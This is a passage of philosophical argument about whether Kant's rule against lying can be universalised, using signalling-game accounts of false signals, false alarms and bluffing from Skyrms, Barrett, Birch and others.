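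Kant's argument was about lies, so one could also ask whether every signal can be false. On Skyrms's account of content, no signal is ever false. Functional content, as Shea and colleagues define it, includes only states in which the sender sometimes sends the signal, so a signal with such content can't be false every time it is sent. Birch's account allows a signal to be false every time, as the rarely used M2 is in Skyrms and Barrett's example, but the receiver can still identify the true state from M2 every time.

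However, everyone can follow the rule Kant discussed, to lie when it is to one's advantage, without every signal being a lie, because lying may not often be advantageous. In Skyrms and Barrett's simulation, lying benefited the sender in only a quarter of the rounds, and the signals kept their meanings. Lying destroys trust in the loan model because a false promise benefits everyone who won't repay.

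Occasional false alarms are therefore a better counterexample to Kant than Skyrms's half-truths. All the senders follow the rule, the lies still work, and each lie moves the receiver's beliefs further from the truth, even if the receiver knows exactly how often senders lie. Paternotte's objection that Skyrms's example leaves out intention applies here too, but bluffing in poker works the same way and is intentional.

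A weaker version of Kant's claim holds if misleading means making the receiver's probabilities less accurate. Senders can't mislead up-to-date receivers with every use of a signal, because some uses must make the receivers' probabilities more accurate. These uses can be rare, and they need not come from more honest senders. For example, a monkey that gives a false alarm today may have given a true one yesterday.
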